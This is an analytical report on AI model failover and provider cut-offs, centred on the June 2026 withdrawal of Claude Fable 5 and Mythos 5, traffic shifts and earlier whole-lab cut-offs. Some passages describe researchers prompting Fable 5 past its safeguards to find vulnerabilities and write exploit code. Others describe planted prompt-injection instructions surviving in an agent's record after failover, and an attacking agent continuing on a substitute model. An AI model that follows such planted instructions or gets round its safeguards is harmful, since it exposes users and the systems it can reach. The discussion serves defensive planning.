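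A firm that switches from Anthropic to Amazon Bedrock may keep a conversation but lose the reasoning behind it, even if it continues to use the same model. Reasoning from Claude Fable 5.2 works only in the account that produced it or a linked one, and a Bedrock account is separate from an Anthropic account.

Failover can also miss answers that fail halfway through. Many programs display text as the model writes it, after the provider has already reported success. LiteLLM warns that if the provider then fails, a program that checks only the status code records the fragment as a complete answer. The letter firm could file half a summary this way without noticing.

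### What stays in place when an agent changes models

An agent consists of a model that reads and writes text and a program around it. The program stores the instructions and the record of the task, holds the credentials and runs the tools. According to DataRobot's *Configure LLM provider fallback*, developers can add failover to an existing agent built with DataRobot's software by replacing one function in its code and leaving the rest unchanged.

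Suppose the letter firm has an agent that reads complaints and pays refunds of up to $100. The lab withdraws the model after the agent has dealt with 39 complaints. Each part of the agent then carries over as follows:

- **Instructions:** The program sends the substitute the same rules, including the $100 limit.
- **Memory:** The substitute receives the record of the 39 finished complaints, so it can see which customers already have their money.
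- **Credentials:** The program still holds the key to the firm's payment system.
- **Tools:** When the substitute asks for a refund, the program pays it just as before.

The payment company would notice nothing. The substitute model might judge complaints differently or misread a rule, but it has the same access as the first model.

The firm wants this continuity during an outage, but it is a problem when the halt is meant to stop the agent. If someone is using an agent to break into computers, withdrawing its model may only change how skilfully the attack continues. The lab can close the account that pays for the model, but it doesn't control the passwords the agent has already collected. To stop the agent completely, someone has to shut down the program or cut off every model it can call. Revoking the passwords limits the damage in the meantime.

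The record can also pass on whatever misled the first model. If an attacker hid instructions in a web page that the agent read, those instructions stay in the record. Anthropic says that developers who remove such text should also remove all the reasoning that came after it. Ordinary failover removes neither, so the substitute model receives the planted instructions and may follow them.

### How many organisations could really switch

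Most large users of AI now have more than one model. Datadog found that more than 70 percent of the organisations in its data used three or more. *Companies spread AI across multiple models amid failures* (Knowles, 2026) gives the figure as 69 percent. The data come from software in use, so they are more reliable than a survey of intentions, but Datadog's customers are unusually serious about running software well. Datadog also counted models rather than providers, and an organisation's three models can all come from OpenAI.

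A survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) asked about families of models, which is closer to counting labs. It found that 81 percent of chief information officers were using or testing three or more families, up from 68 percent a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. The survey covered 100 executives at very large companies, and The Decoder pointed out that a16z is an investor in OpenAI.

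The figures for models in production, meaning in real use, are lower. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reports that 78 percent of the companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44 percent used Anthropic's, so between 22 and 44 percent used both. Counting other pairs of labs would raise the total, but 81 percent is clearly too high an estimate of how many companies could move their live work between OpenAI and Anthropic.

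Even companies that use models from more than one lab may have no backup. Datadog attributes the trend to teams choosing different models for different jobs, such as a cheap one for sorting documents and an expensive one for analysis. If a company uses Claude for programming and GPT for customer service, losing either lab stops one of those jobs until someone switches it to the other model.

Dataiku, which sells AI software, reports that 55 percent of chief information officers have changed models at least once, mainly to save money. Developers have time to rewrite instructions and compare results when a change is planned, but a withdrawal may leave them only a few hours, or none, to do so.

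GitLab, a platform for software developers, has published its emergency procedure in *AI Gateway*. An engineer changes a stored setting that lists the models for each feature, then restarts the service. This takes about 2 to 5 minutes, compared with 30 to 60 minutes for a normal software update. With an automatic switch, users could get answers in seconds.

GitLab's examples switch between Google, Amazon and Anthropic as hosts for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That would work if one host failed, but not if Anthropic withdrew the model. The same setting could name another lab's model if GitLab had already connected it and checked that GitLab's features worked with it. A company would also need a high enough usage limit at the second lab, which may be busy with other displaced customers.

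Only a test can show whether failover works. LiteLLM advises firms to cause a real provider error in a test system and then send a normal request. Older versions of its gateway let developers simulate a failure by adding a flag to a request, but the gateway has ignored these flags since version 1.85.0. A developer who still used one would get a normal answer from the first model and might conclude that the backup was working.

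A firm that checks only whether its program is producing answers could run on its backup for weeks without knowing. After a successful switch, the response looks normal, and LiteLLM records the change only in its logs and in technical headers that users do not see.

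## What happened when Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were withdrawn in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and withdrew both that Friday night. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Its users needed a substitute for those 18 days but could still use every other Claude model.

### From launch to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

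The events that led to the withdrawal began when Amazon shared a report with government officials on a Thursday night, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and have it identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

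The export-control directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It immediately barred access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A source told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull its new model, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

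If the 90 minutes began when the letter arrived, some customers kept access well past the deadline. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), both from services that collect status notices, record when Anthropic and Amazon announced the suspension. Pingoru's copy of a Netlify notice gives the time for Netlify, a web-hosting company with its own AI gateway. The only precise time for an actual cut-off comes from Simon Willison's script.

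| Eastern time | Event | Time since the directive |
|---|---|---|
| June 12, 5:21 pm | Anthropic received the directive | none |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon announced the suspension on Bedrock | 4 h 5 min |
| 9:59 pm | Willison's script got its first 404 error | 4 h 38 min |
| June 13, 4:25 am | Netlify told customers that requests to Fable 5 were failing | 11 h 4 min |

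Fable 5 therefore kept responding to at least one customer's requests for more than an hour after Anthropic announced the model's suspension. The times of the other notices don't reliably show when access ended either. Netlify's customers had probably been getting errors for hours before the company told them why.

### How the halt reached the hosts and gateways

Amazon revoked access at Anthropic's request. Amazon said in its notice that the request covered all users in all regions and was meant to support compliance with the directive, and that other models were unaffected.

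Microsoft's GitHub suspended Fable 5 across Copilot, its programming assistant, on the same day. GitHub (2026) cited Anthropic's announcement and directed users to Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. There is less evidence about Microsoft Foundry. The State of AI, a newsletter, reported that Microsoft's services lost the models in the same way, and on June 30 Anthropic listed Foundry among the platforms where it still had to restore access.

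Google left even less of a record. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Fable 5's arrival on June 9 but not its removal. Google Cloud later promised in a forum post that Fable 5 would "also be returning soon", so it must have stopped serving the model at some point.

With every host closed, gateways had nowhere to send requests for Fable 5. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* told customers that the company did not know if or when the model would return. Netlify marked its incident "resolved" on June 15, although Fable 5 stayed offline for another two weeks, so a customer who watched only Netlify's status page could have concluded the model was back.

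One letter to the lab was enough to stop the whole chain, with no separate order to the hosts or gateways.

### Whether access survived anywhere

No host is known to have kept serving Fable 5 after the night of June 12. AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status* tested the model every five minutes, directly at Anthropic and through OpenRouter, and listed it as offline from that date. The checks covered only these two public routes, so they could not have detected a private arrangement.

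The closest case to continued access was at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter. One said some analysts had learned they would lose Mythos 5. The other said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements, but those were older models that the directive did not name.

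The NSA's loss of Mythos also shows how far the withdrawal went beyond the directive, which was aimed at foreign nationals, not American intelligence agencies. An Economist editor quoted a US official as saying that the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, lost the model because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing.

### The return

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day.

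The Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod reported in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that it got answers from Fable 5 on Amazon's cloud on July 1. GitHub announced that Copilot had the model back on the same day. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft Foundry regained access soon after July 1.

Anthropic reported that Fable 5's stricter safety filters blocked the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The filters also blocked some harmless programming requests, which went to Opus 4.8 instead, so some users got a weaker model for part of their work even after the halt ended.

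### Where OpenRouter's traffic went

The most detailed account of where users went is *Quantitative Analysis*, a post on the website yage.ai. It adds up the daily prompt tokens (the text that models read) for 446 models on OpenRouter and groups them by company. It concludes that Anthropic lost ground during the ban and that GLM, a family of models from the Chinese lab Z.ai, gained most of what Anthropic lost.

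OpenRouter handled about 24 trillion prompt tokens in the week of June 2–8, 29 trillion in the week of Fable 5's release and 32 trillion in the last full week of June. The table gives each company's published share. The last column shows the shares multiplied by these totals, except for GLM's figure, which comes from the post's daily counts.

| Company | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 23–29 | Change in weekly tokens, June 9–15 to June 23–29 |
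|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −0.3 trillion |
| GLM (Z.ai) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +1.9 trillion |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +0.6 trillion |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.7 trillion |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | about 0 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | −0.2 trillion |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.6% | −0.4 trillion |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% | −0.9 trillion |

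Anthropic's volume fell about 5 percent, from 5.95 to 5.63 trillion tokens. Google and Tencent also lost volume in the post's own figures, and the post is wrong to call Anthropic the only major company that missed out on the growth. MiniMax lost almost three times as many tokens as Anthropic did, without any export order, so shares on OpenRouter evidently move this much for ordinary reasons.

The starting week also matters, because June 9–15 was the week of Fable 5's launch, when many developers were trying it out. Anthropic's volume in late June was about 23 percent higher than in the week before the launch, and its share was only 1.5 points lower.

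The post also gives GLM a share of zero for the first two weeks of June, yet reports that an older model, GLM-5.1, was handling about 63 billion tokens a day, or 1.8 percent of the first week's total. The published shares seem to count only the new GLM-5.2. With both models included, GLM's share rose from about 1.3 percent in the release week to 7.2 percent in late June, a gain of 5.9 percentage points instead of 6.7.

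The eight companies' shares add up to 99.9 percent in the release week but 95.2 percent two weeks later. If the earlier percentages left out every other company, part of Anthropic's decline comes from a change in method. Anthropic's share of the eight companies' total fell by 2.2 points, rather than 3.1.

The post also gets some dates wrong. It dates the release of GLM-5.2 to one day after the June 12 ban, but the model was released four days after it, on June 16. It also gives the wrong date, July 3, for Fable 5's return. These errors don't affect the token counts, but the first makes the link between the ban and GLM's rise look closer than it was.

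### Whether GLM-5.2 took Fable 5's users

GLM-5.1's traffic fell when Fable 5 disappeared, although it should have risen at once if users had left Fable 5 for GLM. The model handled 42 billion tokens on Saturday, June 13, 36 billion on Sunday and 50 billion on Monday, all below its usual 63 billion. On Tuesday, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, GLM-5.1's traffic jumped to 231 billion. GLM-5.2 overtook it within two days.

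This timing suggests that the launch of GLM-5.2 mattered more than the withdrawal. GLM-5.2 had published weights, an MIT licence and a price about a tenth of Fable 5's, and two programming tools, Cline and Kilo Code, added it on the day of release. It would probably have attracted many users in any month. TLDR (2026), a daily newsletter, listed it as new on June 15, so some developers may have known of it a day before the release date usually given.

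The withdrawal may still have helped GLM-5.2. Developers who had just lost the strongest programming model had a reason to try a new one, and news coverage often mentioned the two events together. But GLM-5.2 would still have undercut Fable 5 on price if Fable 5 had remained available, and the traffic data cannot separate the two causes.

Token counts also understate any move to OpenAI. According to the post, GPT-5.5 used about 16,000 tokens on a task for which Opus 4.8 used 41,000 and GLM-5.2 used 42,000. A developer who moved such a task from Opus 4.8 to GPT-5.5 would take 41,000 tokens from Anthropic's count and add only 16,000 to OpenAI's. If that ratio held generally, the work behind OpenAI's gain of 0.6 trillion tokens would have used about 1.5 trillion on Opus 4.8.

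### How much traffic stayed with Claude

*Quantitative Analysis* gives no separate volume for Fable 5, but Anthropic's weekly totals allow a rough estimate of how much of its traffic moved to other Claude models. Let F be the number of tokens Fable 5 would have handled in a full week, and r the fraction of them that stayed with Anthropic after the withdrawal. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

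- Customers could use Fable 5 for half of the week of June 9–15, and used it at a steady rate.
- A task takes as many tokens on another Claude model as on Fable 5.
- The fraction that stayed was the same just after the withdrawal as it was two weeks later.
- Ordinary demand for other Claude models started at the level of June 2–8, which was 19.1 percent of 24 trillion, or 4.58 trillion.
- Apart from any steady growth in that demand, nothing else changed Anthropic's traffic.

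Write B₁ for ordinary demand in the release week and B₂ for ordinary demand in the last week of June. In trillions of tokens:

- Release week: 5.95 = B₁ + ½F + ½rF
- Last week of June: 5.63 = B₂ + rF

If ordinary demand did not grow, B₁ and B₂ are both 4.58, and the second equation gives rF = 1.05. Substituting this into the first gives F = 1.69, so r is 1.05 / 1.69, or 62 percent. The table shows that the result depends heavily on growth.

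| Growth in ordinary demand for other Claude models | B₂ | Fable 5 traffic that stayed (rF) | Fraction that stayed (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.58 trillion | 1.05 trillion | 62% |
| Half as fast as OpenRouter's total | 5.35 trillion | 0.28 trillion | 19% |
| As fast as OpenRouter's total | 6.11 trillion | below zero | no possible value |

In the last row, Anthropic's actual traffic is lower than ordinary demand alone would have produced, so it must also have lost requests that had nothing to do with Fable 5. GLM-5.2 could have taken some of those, and outages may account for a few more. Pingoru's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8* (2026) records two hours of errors on June 17, and The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) describes errors across several Claude models on June 23. But Anthropic also had errors in the week of the launch, so outages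 are a weak explanation for the difference between the weeks.

The 62 percent in the first row is probably too high, unless GLM-5.2 also attracted many people who had never used Fable 5. That row implies that Fable 5 would have supplied about 27 percent of Anthropic's tokens in a full week. When the model came back in July, it took 13.2 percent of all spending on Vercel's gateway, and Anthropic as a whole took 65.1 percent, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. Fable 5 thus accounted for about a fifth of Anthropic's spending there and, because it cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, perhaps a tenth of its tokens.

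Other evidence suggests that staying with Claude was the easiest choice. The error message recommended Opus 4.8, and anyone who had adopted Fable 5 that week had probably been using another model a few days earlier. A log from IsDown (2026) shows errors on Opus 4.8 from 10:03 pm on June 12, four minutes after Willison's script lost access to Fable 5. Traffic moving from Fable 5 could have caused these errors, though at least one Claude model had failed every day that week.

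### Better measures than OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a small part of Anthropic's business. Asplund (2026), in *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy*, estimated OpenRouter's annualised revenue at $50 million in March 2026. Asplund reports that OpenRouter charges a fee of roughly 5 percent, which implies that its customers spend about $1 billion a year on all models. Evans (2026), in *31 June 2026*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $47 billion. Even if all the spending on OpenRouter had gone to Anthropic, it would have been about 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

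Vercel's gateway has more customers who pay for expensive models. Anthropic's share of spending there was 65 percent in May, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). It was 61 percent in June and 65.1 percent in July. Fable 5's absence alone cannot explain the fall in June, even though the timing fits, because nobody could buy the model in May. The share had also been 61 percent in April.

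Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that total spending on the gateway rose by 27 percent in June. Anthropic's revenue from the gateway therefore grew by about 19 percent in the month it lost its best model. GLM-5.2 became one of the gateway's top models by volume within two weeks, but customers were already moving to cheap open-weight models. DeepSeek's share of tokens had jumped from under 1 percent to 17 percent in May.

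Ramp, a company that handles business spending, counts how many US businesses pay each AI lab. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that Anthropic's share rose by 1.4 points in June to 42.4 percent, while OpenAI's fell by 0.1 points to 39.5 percent. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that Anthropic gained another 1.1 points in July. These figures rule out a large loss of business customers but not a partial shift, because a business that moved half its work to GLM-5.2 and kept one Claude subscription would still count as an Anthropic customer.

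Many of these businesses had barely begun to use Fable 5. At launch, AWS opened access gradually, offered the model on Bedrock in two regions, and required customers to opt in to sharing data with Anthropic. Copilot's business customers had to turn the model on themselves. Two months after its release, Fable 5 made up only 11 percent of companies' spending on Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026).

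### What the withdrawal removed

The halt had almost completely removed the models themselves within a day, but it is harder to judge whether it removed a dangerous capability.

Anthropic first responded to the order by saying that other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. It spent the next two weeks testing this claim by giving the same tasks to less capable models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, were among those that could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, down to Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce Fable 5's demonstration of how to exploit one flaw. If these results are right, anyone who wanted that particular help could have got it from another model throughout the ban.

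The tests have limits apart from Anthropic's interest in the outcome. In its June 12 statement, the company described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had seen as minor, relatively simple and previously known. A test that even the weakest model passes cannot show how far ahead the strongest one is. Officials may also have worried less about the flaws in the report than about what else the same technique could unlock. Anthropic responds that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

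No remaining model matched Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on harder work. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so the Glasswing partners had no equivalent to switch to. Fable 5 solved 80.3 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, compared with 69.2 percent for Opus 4.8, according to Claude Marketplaces. A developer who fell back to Opus 4.8 could expect about 56 percent more failures on similar problems.

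Users had few ways to recover that difference. OpenRouter marketed Fusion, a service that combines several models, as offering Fable-level performance at half the price. OpenAI had a new model, GPT-5.6, but *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government asked the company to limit its release to vetted partners. With that request, Washington was restricting the strongest new models from two labs at once. This came closer to withholding a level of capability than the order to Anthropic did alone.

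The withdrawal had no visible effect on total AI use. OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose from 29 to 32 trillion tokens while Fable 5 was offline, and Vercel's customers used 29 percent more tokens in June than in May. Some people may have put off work until Fable 5 returned, but too few to show up in these totals.

### Why this was not a test of halting a lab

A developer who lost access to Fable 5 kept the same Anthropic account, API key, contract and usage limits, and often had to change only the model name. If the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, the developer would have needed an account with another lab and instructions that worked on that lab's models.

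Businesses could increase their use of Claude during the halt. On June 29, Microsoft made other Claude models generally available in Foundry, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026). A company could have started its first Claude project that day and seen no effect of the export order except a missing entry in the list of models.

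Rival labs had to absorb at most a fraction of Anthropic's traffic. Anthropic's remaining models handled 5.63 trillion prompt tokens on OpenRouter in the last week of June, more than three times the highest estimate above for a full week of Fable 5. On Vercel's gateway in July, customers spent about five times as much on all Anthropic models combined as on Fable 5 alone. If the whole lab had been halted, all of those customers would have been looking for another supplier on the same evening.

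## Cut-offs of a whole provider: China, Windsurf and US federal agencies

No frontier lab has yet stopped serving all its customers at once, but some groups of users have lost all or most of their access to one lab. OpenAI blocked API traffic from China in July 2024. Anthropic cut the capacity it sold to Windsurf, a coding tool, in June 2025. In February 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude. Unlike the June 2026 withdrawal, these cut-offs forced users to replace a lab and not just a model.

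### OpenAI and China, 2024

OpenAI had never officially offered its services in mainland China or Hong Kong. Developers there used them anyway by sending requests through proxies, which are servers elsewhere that pass traffic on, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers*. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* cites a report in Securities Times, a Chinese newspaper, that OpenAI had enforced its restrictions only lightly.

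In late June 2024, OpenAI gave developers about two weeks' notice by email that it would start blocking API traffic from countries it did not support. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) reported that the block would begin on July 9 and that the unsupported countries included China, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

Some developers could not tell whether the rule applied to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who received the warning but did not know which of several API keys was producing the forbidden traffic. After repeated questions, OpenAI's support team said the requests came from China or Hong Kong, apparently because of a small program on Cloudflare's network that accounted for about 5 percent of the traffic. A location-based block depends on where a request seems to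 come from, so it can affect a developer in a supported country whose software runs on a server in Hong Kong, and miss a developer in Shanghai who rents a server in Singapore.

Chinese labs began competing for OpenAI's customers before the block took effect. By June 25, Alibaba and the start-up Zhipu had posted notices inviting developers to switch, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Baidu offered customers free use of its Ernie 3.5 model in proportion to their OpenAI usage, and Zhipu offered 150 million free tokens. These offers covered the running costs of a trial, but developers still had to rewrite their instructions and test them on the new model.

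OpenAI closed its own API to China, but Microsoft, OpenAI's main host, said that its Azure OpenAI service had not changed and that eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models in data centres outside the country. Companies with a Microsoft contract, such as a bank in Shanghai, could therefore keep the same model by changing hosts. This option was not open to a student with only a personal OpenAI account.

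*OpenAI Blocked API Traffic from China, Shaking Up Global AI Landscape* (Agarwal, 2024) reported on July 11 that the block was in force and had affected many developers. There is no public count of how many switched to a Chinese model, moved to Azure or hid their location better, so it is impossible to say how completely the block worked.

Since then, Zhipu has become Z.ai, the lab behind GLM-5.2, and Chinese models now handle much of OpenRouter's traffic. OpenAI's block may have sent these labs some early customers, but it probably explains little of their later growth, because they were already building and selling models. A developer in China who lost access to an American lab's models today would have much stronger domestic models to choose from than developers had then. But resellers still find buyers for Claude in China, so domestic models have not replaced American ones for everyone.

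### Windsurf, 2025

Windsurf sells a code editor in which programmers choose a model to write and change code. In early June 2025, it announced that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all the capacity it sold directly to Windsurf for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the version of 3.7 Sonnet that reasons before answering. Windsurf said in its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) that it had received less than a week's notice.

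Anthropic had commercial reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had wanted to pay for the full capacity, according to The American Bazaar.

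Windsurf already bought some Claude capacity from other hosts, but not enough to serve all its users. It took several steps to make that capacity last:

- **Fewer users:** It removed direct access to the three models for free users and, as Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access* reported, for people on a trial of the paid plan.
- **A cheaper rival:** It cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1 credit to 0.75. A user with 300 credits could now send 400 requests to Gemini instead of 300.
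- **Customers' own keys:** Users without direct access could still open an account with Anthropic and enter their own API key in Windsurf. Anthropic then billed them directly.

Suppose Windsurf's users had been sending 1,000 Claude requests a minute, 900 to Anthropic and 100 to other hosts. If cutting off free users removed 400 of these and the discount moved another 300 to Gemini, the other hosts would still have had to handle 300, three times their previous load. Provider failover could redirect requests to these hosts, but they had too little headroom, the extra load a provider can take before it slows down or refuses requests. This is why Windsurf warned paying users of short-term capacity problems even after it had cut demand.

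Windsurf's users got around the cut-off without breaking any rule by using their own Anthropic keys. Anthropic had stopped selling to Windsurf but would still sell to the programmers who used it. Those programmers now had to pay Anthropic and handle the paperwork themselves, and stay within the usage limits on a new account.

On July 16, about six weeks after the announcement, Windsurf gave all paying users direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model than the ones it had lost. Free users still had to bring their own key. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf had fallen through by then, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had agreed on July 14 to buy the company. The timing suggests that Anthropic had been more worried about the buyer than about computing power, although Anthropic was also adding capacity at Amazon that summer.

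### Civilian agencies, 2026

In the federal case, the customer ended the relationship. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then said he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

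Reports differ on how long agencies had to stop using Anthropic's technology. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* says most had to stop immediately and only the Pentagon had six months. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* says all had six months. Many civilian agencies acted within days in any case. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the government, announced it was removing Anthropic from its shared AI platform and its main purchasing catalogue. It also ended a deal that had made Claude available across the government, as Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported.

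| Agency | What it did | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | Changed the model behind its chatbot, StateChat | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 |
| Health and Human Services | Told staff to use other chatbots | ChatGPT or Gemini |
| Treasury | Dropped Claude | Not named |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Ended all use of Anthropic's products | Not named |
| NASA, Office of Personnel Management, International Trade Administration | Stopped or planned to stop | Not named |
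| Veterans Affairs, Energy, Homeland Security, Labor, Interior | Did not answer questions about their plans | Unknown |

The entries in the last two rows come from FedScoop, which asked agencies what they were doing with their Claude tools. An agency that didn't answer may still have stopped using Claude, but nobody outside the agency can say when.

The State Department's switch is the best documented. By March 2, three days after the order, the department had told staff in a memo that StateChat would use GPT-4.1 "for now", according to The Star's *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026). Employees who had built their own assistants on Claude had until March 6 to move them to another approved model, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026).

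The quick switch left the department with a somewhat worse model. TechRadar's *Anthropic's Claude models are no longer available* reports that StateChat had been running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and that the replacement model's information ended in May 2024. A diplomat who asked about a government formed in 2025 could get an answer about the previous one unless they supplied a newer document. The Decoder called the replacement, GPT-4.1, outdated. OpenAI had better models by then, so the department evidently chose one it could install immediately.

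The government-wide ban lasted five weeks in practice. On March 26, a federal judge in California paused it but delayed the order by seven days so the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). GSA (2026) then restored Anthropic to its earlier status and said it would offer the company's models in its own chatbot. MLex's *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* reported that workers were hearing they could return to Claude for Government, the version sold to agencies.

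Agencies that had paused their Claude projects could therefore resume them in April, but those that had already rewritten their tools for another lab had less reason to return, and there is no public count of how many did. Anthropic kept supplying Claude to agencies that wanted it. It added Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government on September 9, eight days after the model's general release, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026). Agencies could buy Claude for $1 per user until October 31, according to Will's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (2026).

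### The Pentagon's slower move

The Pentagon had much more time than the civilian agencies and used all of it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, which made September 2 the deadline. On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of the move off Claude on classified systems was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Michael did not explain whether the figure counted systems, users or work done.

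One reason for the delay was the lack of a ready substitute. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified systems, and until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on them, according to Scientific American. A rival had to pass the same security checks before anyone could switch to it. Changing the software was probably a smaller obstacle. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the magazine that Claude sat on top of existing programs and worked more like a chatbot than an agent.

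Some users also resisted. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported in March that some military users were moving slowly and others were preparing to go back to Claude because they expected the dispute to end. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, were still using Mythos 5 when they lost access in June, three months after the designation.

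Work moved to OpenAI's ChatGPT and to Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. Maven, a Palantir system that the military uses to analyse battlefield data, had switched months before September. On August 31, both models joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for its staff (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

Officials and users disagree about what the military lost. In March, an IT contractor told Air Force Times that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers. In September, Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that the military had already replaced Claude with no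 effect on operations. Michael had defended the ban and Palantir sells Maven, so both had reason to describe the change as painless. The contractor also spoke six months earlier, so the two sides may have been judging different models.

Another official told Vincent that a personal Claude subscription at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Most of that difference probably has little to do with the choice of lab. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no API, could not run agents and did not connect to email. The Pentagon would have had the same problems if it had kept Claude on the same restricted portal.

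Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never have been "solely reliant on one model", whichever lab made it. The military now has several models, which should make the next switch faster.

Two court rulings have left civilian agencies free to use Claude, while the Pentagon may ban it from its own systems and its contractors' work on them. In August, the California court found the government-wide measures unlawful and barred the administration from enforcing them, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a separate law. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued on November 20 that the court probably would.

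### Notice, destination and delay

The table treats the civilian agencies and the Pentagon separately because their deadlines were so different.

| | China, 2024 | Windsurf, 2025 | Civilian agencies, 2026 | Pentagon, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ended access | OpenAI | Anthropic | The US government | The US government |
| Notice | About two weeks | Less than a week | Little or none | About six months |
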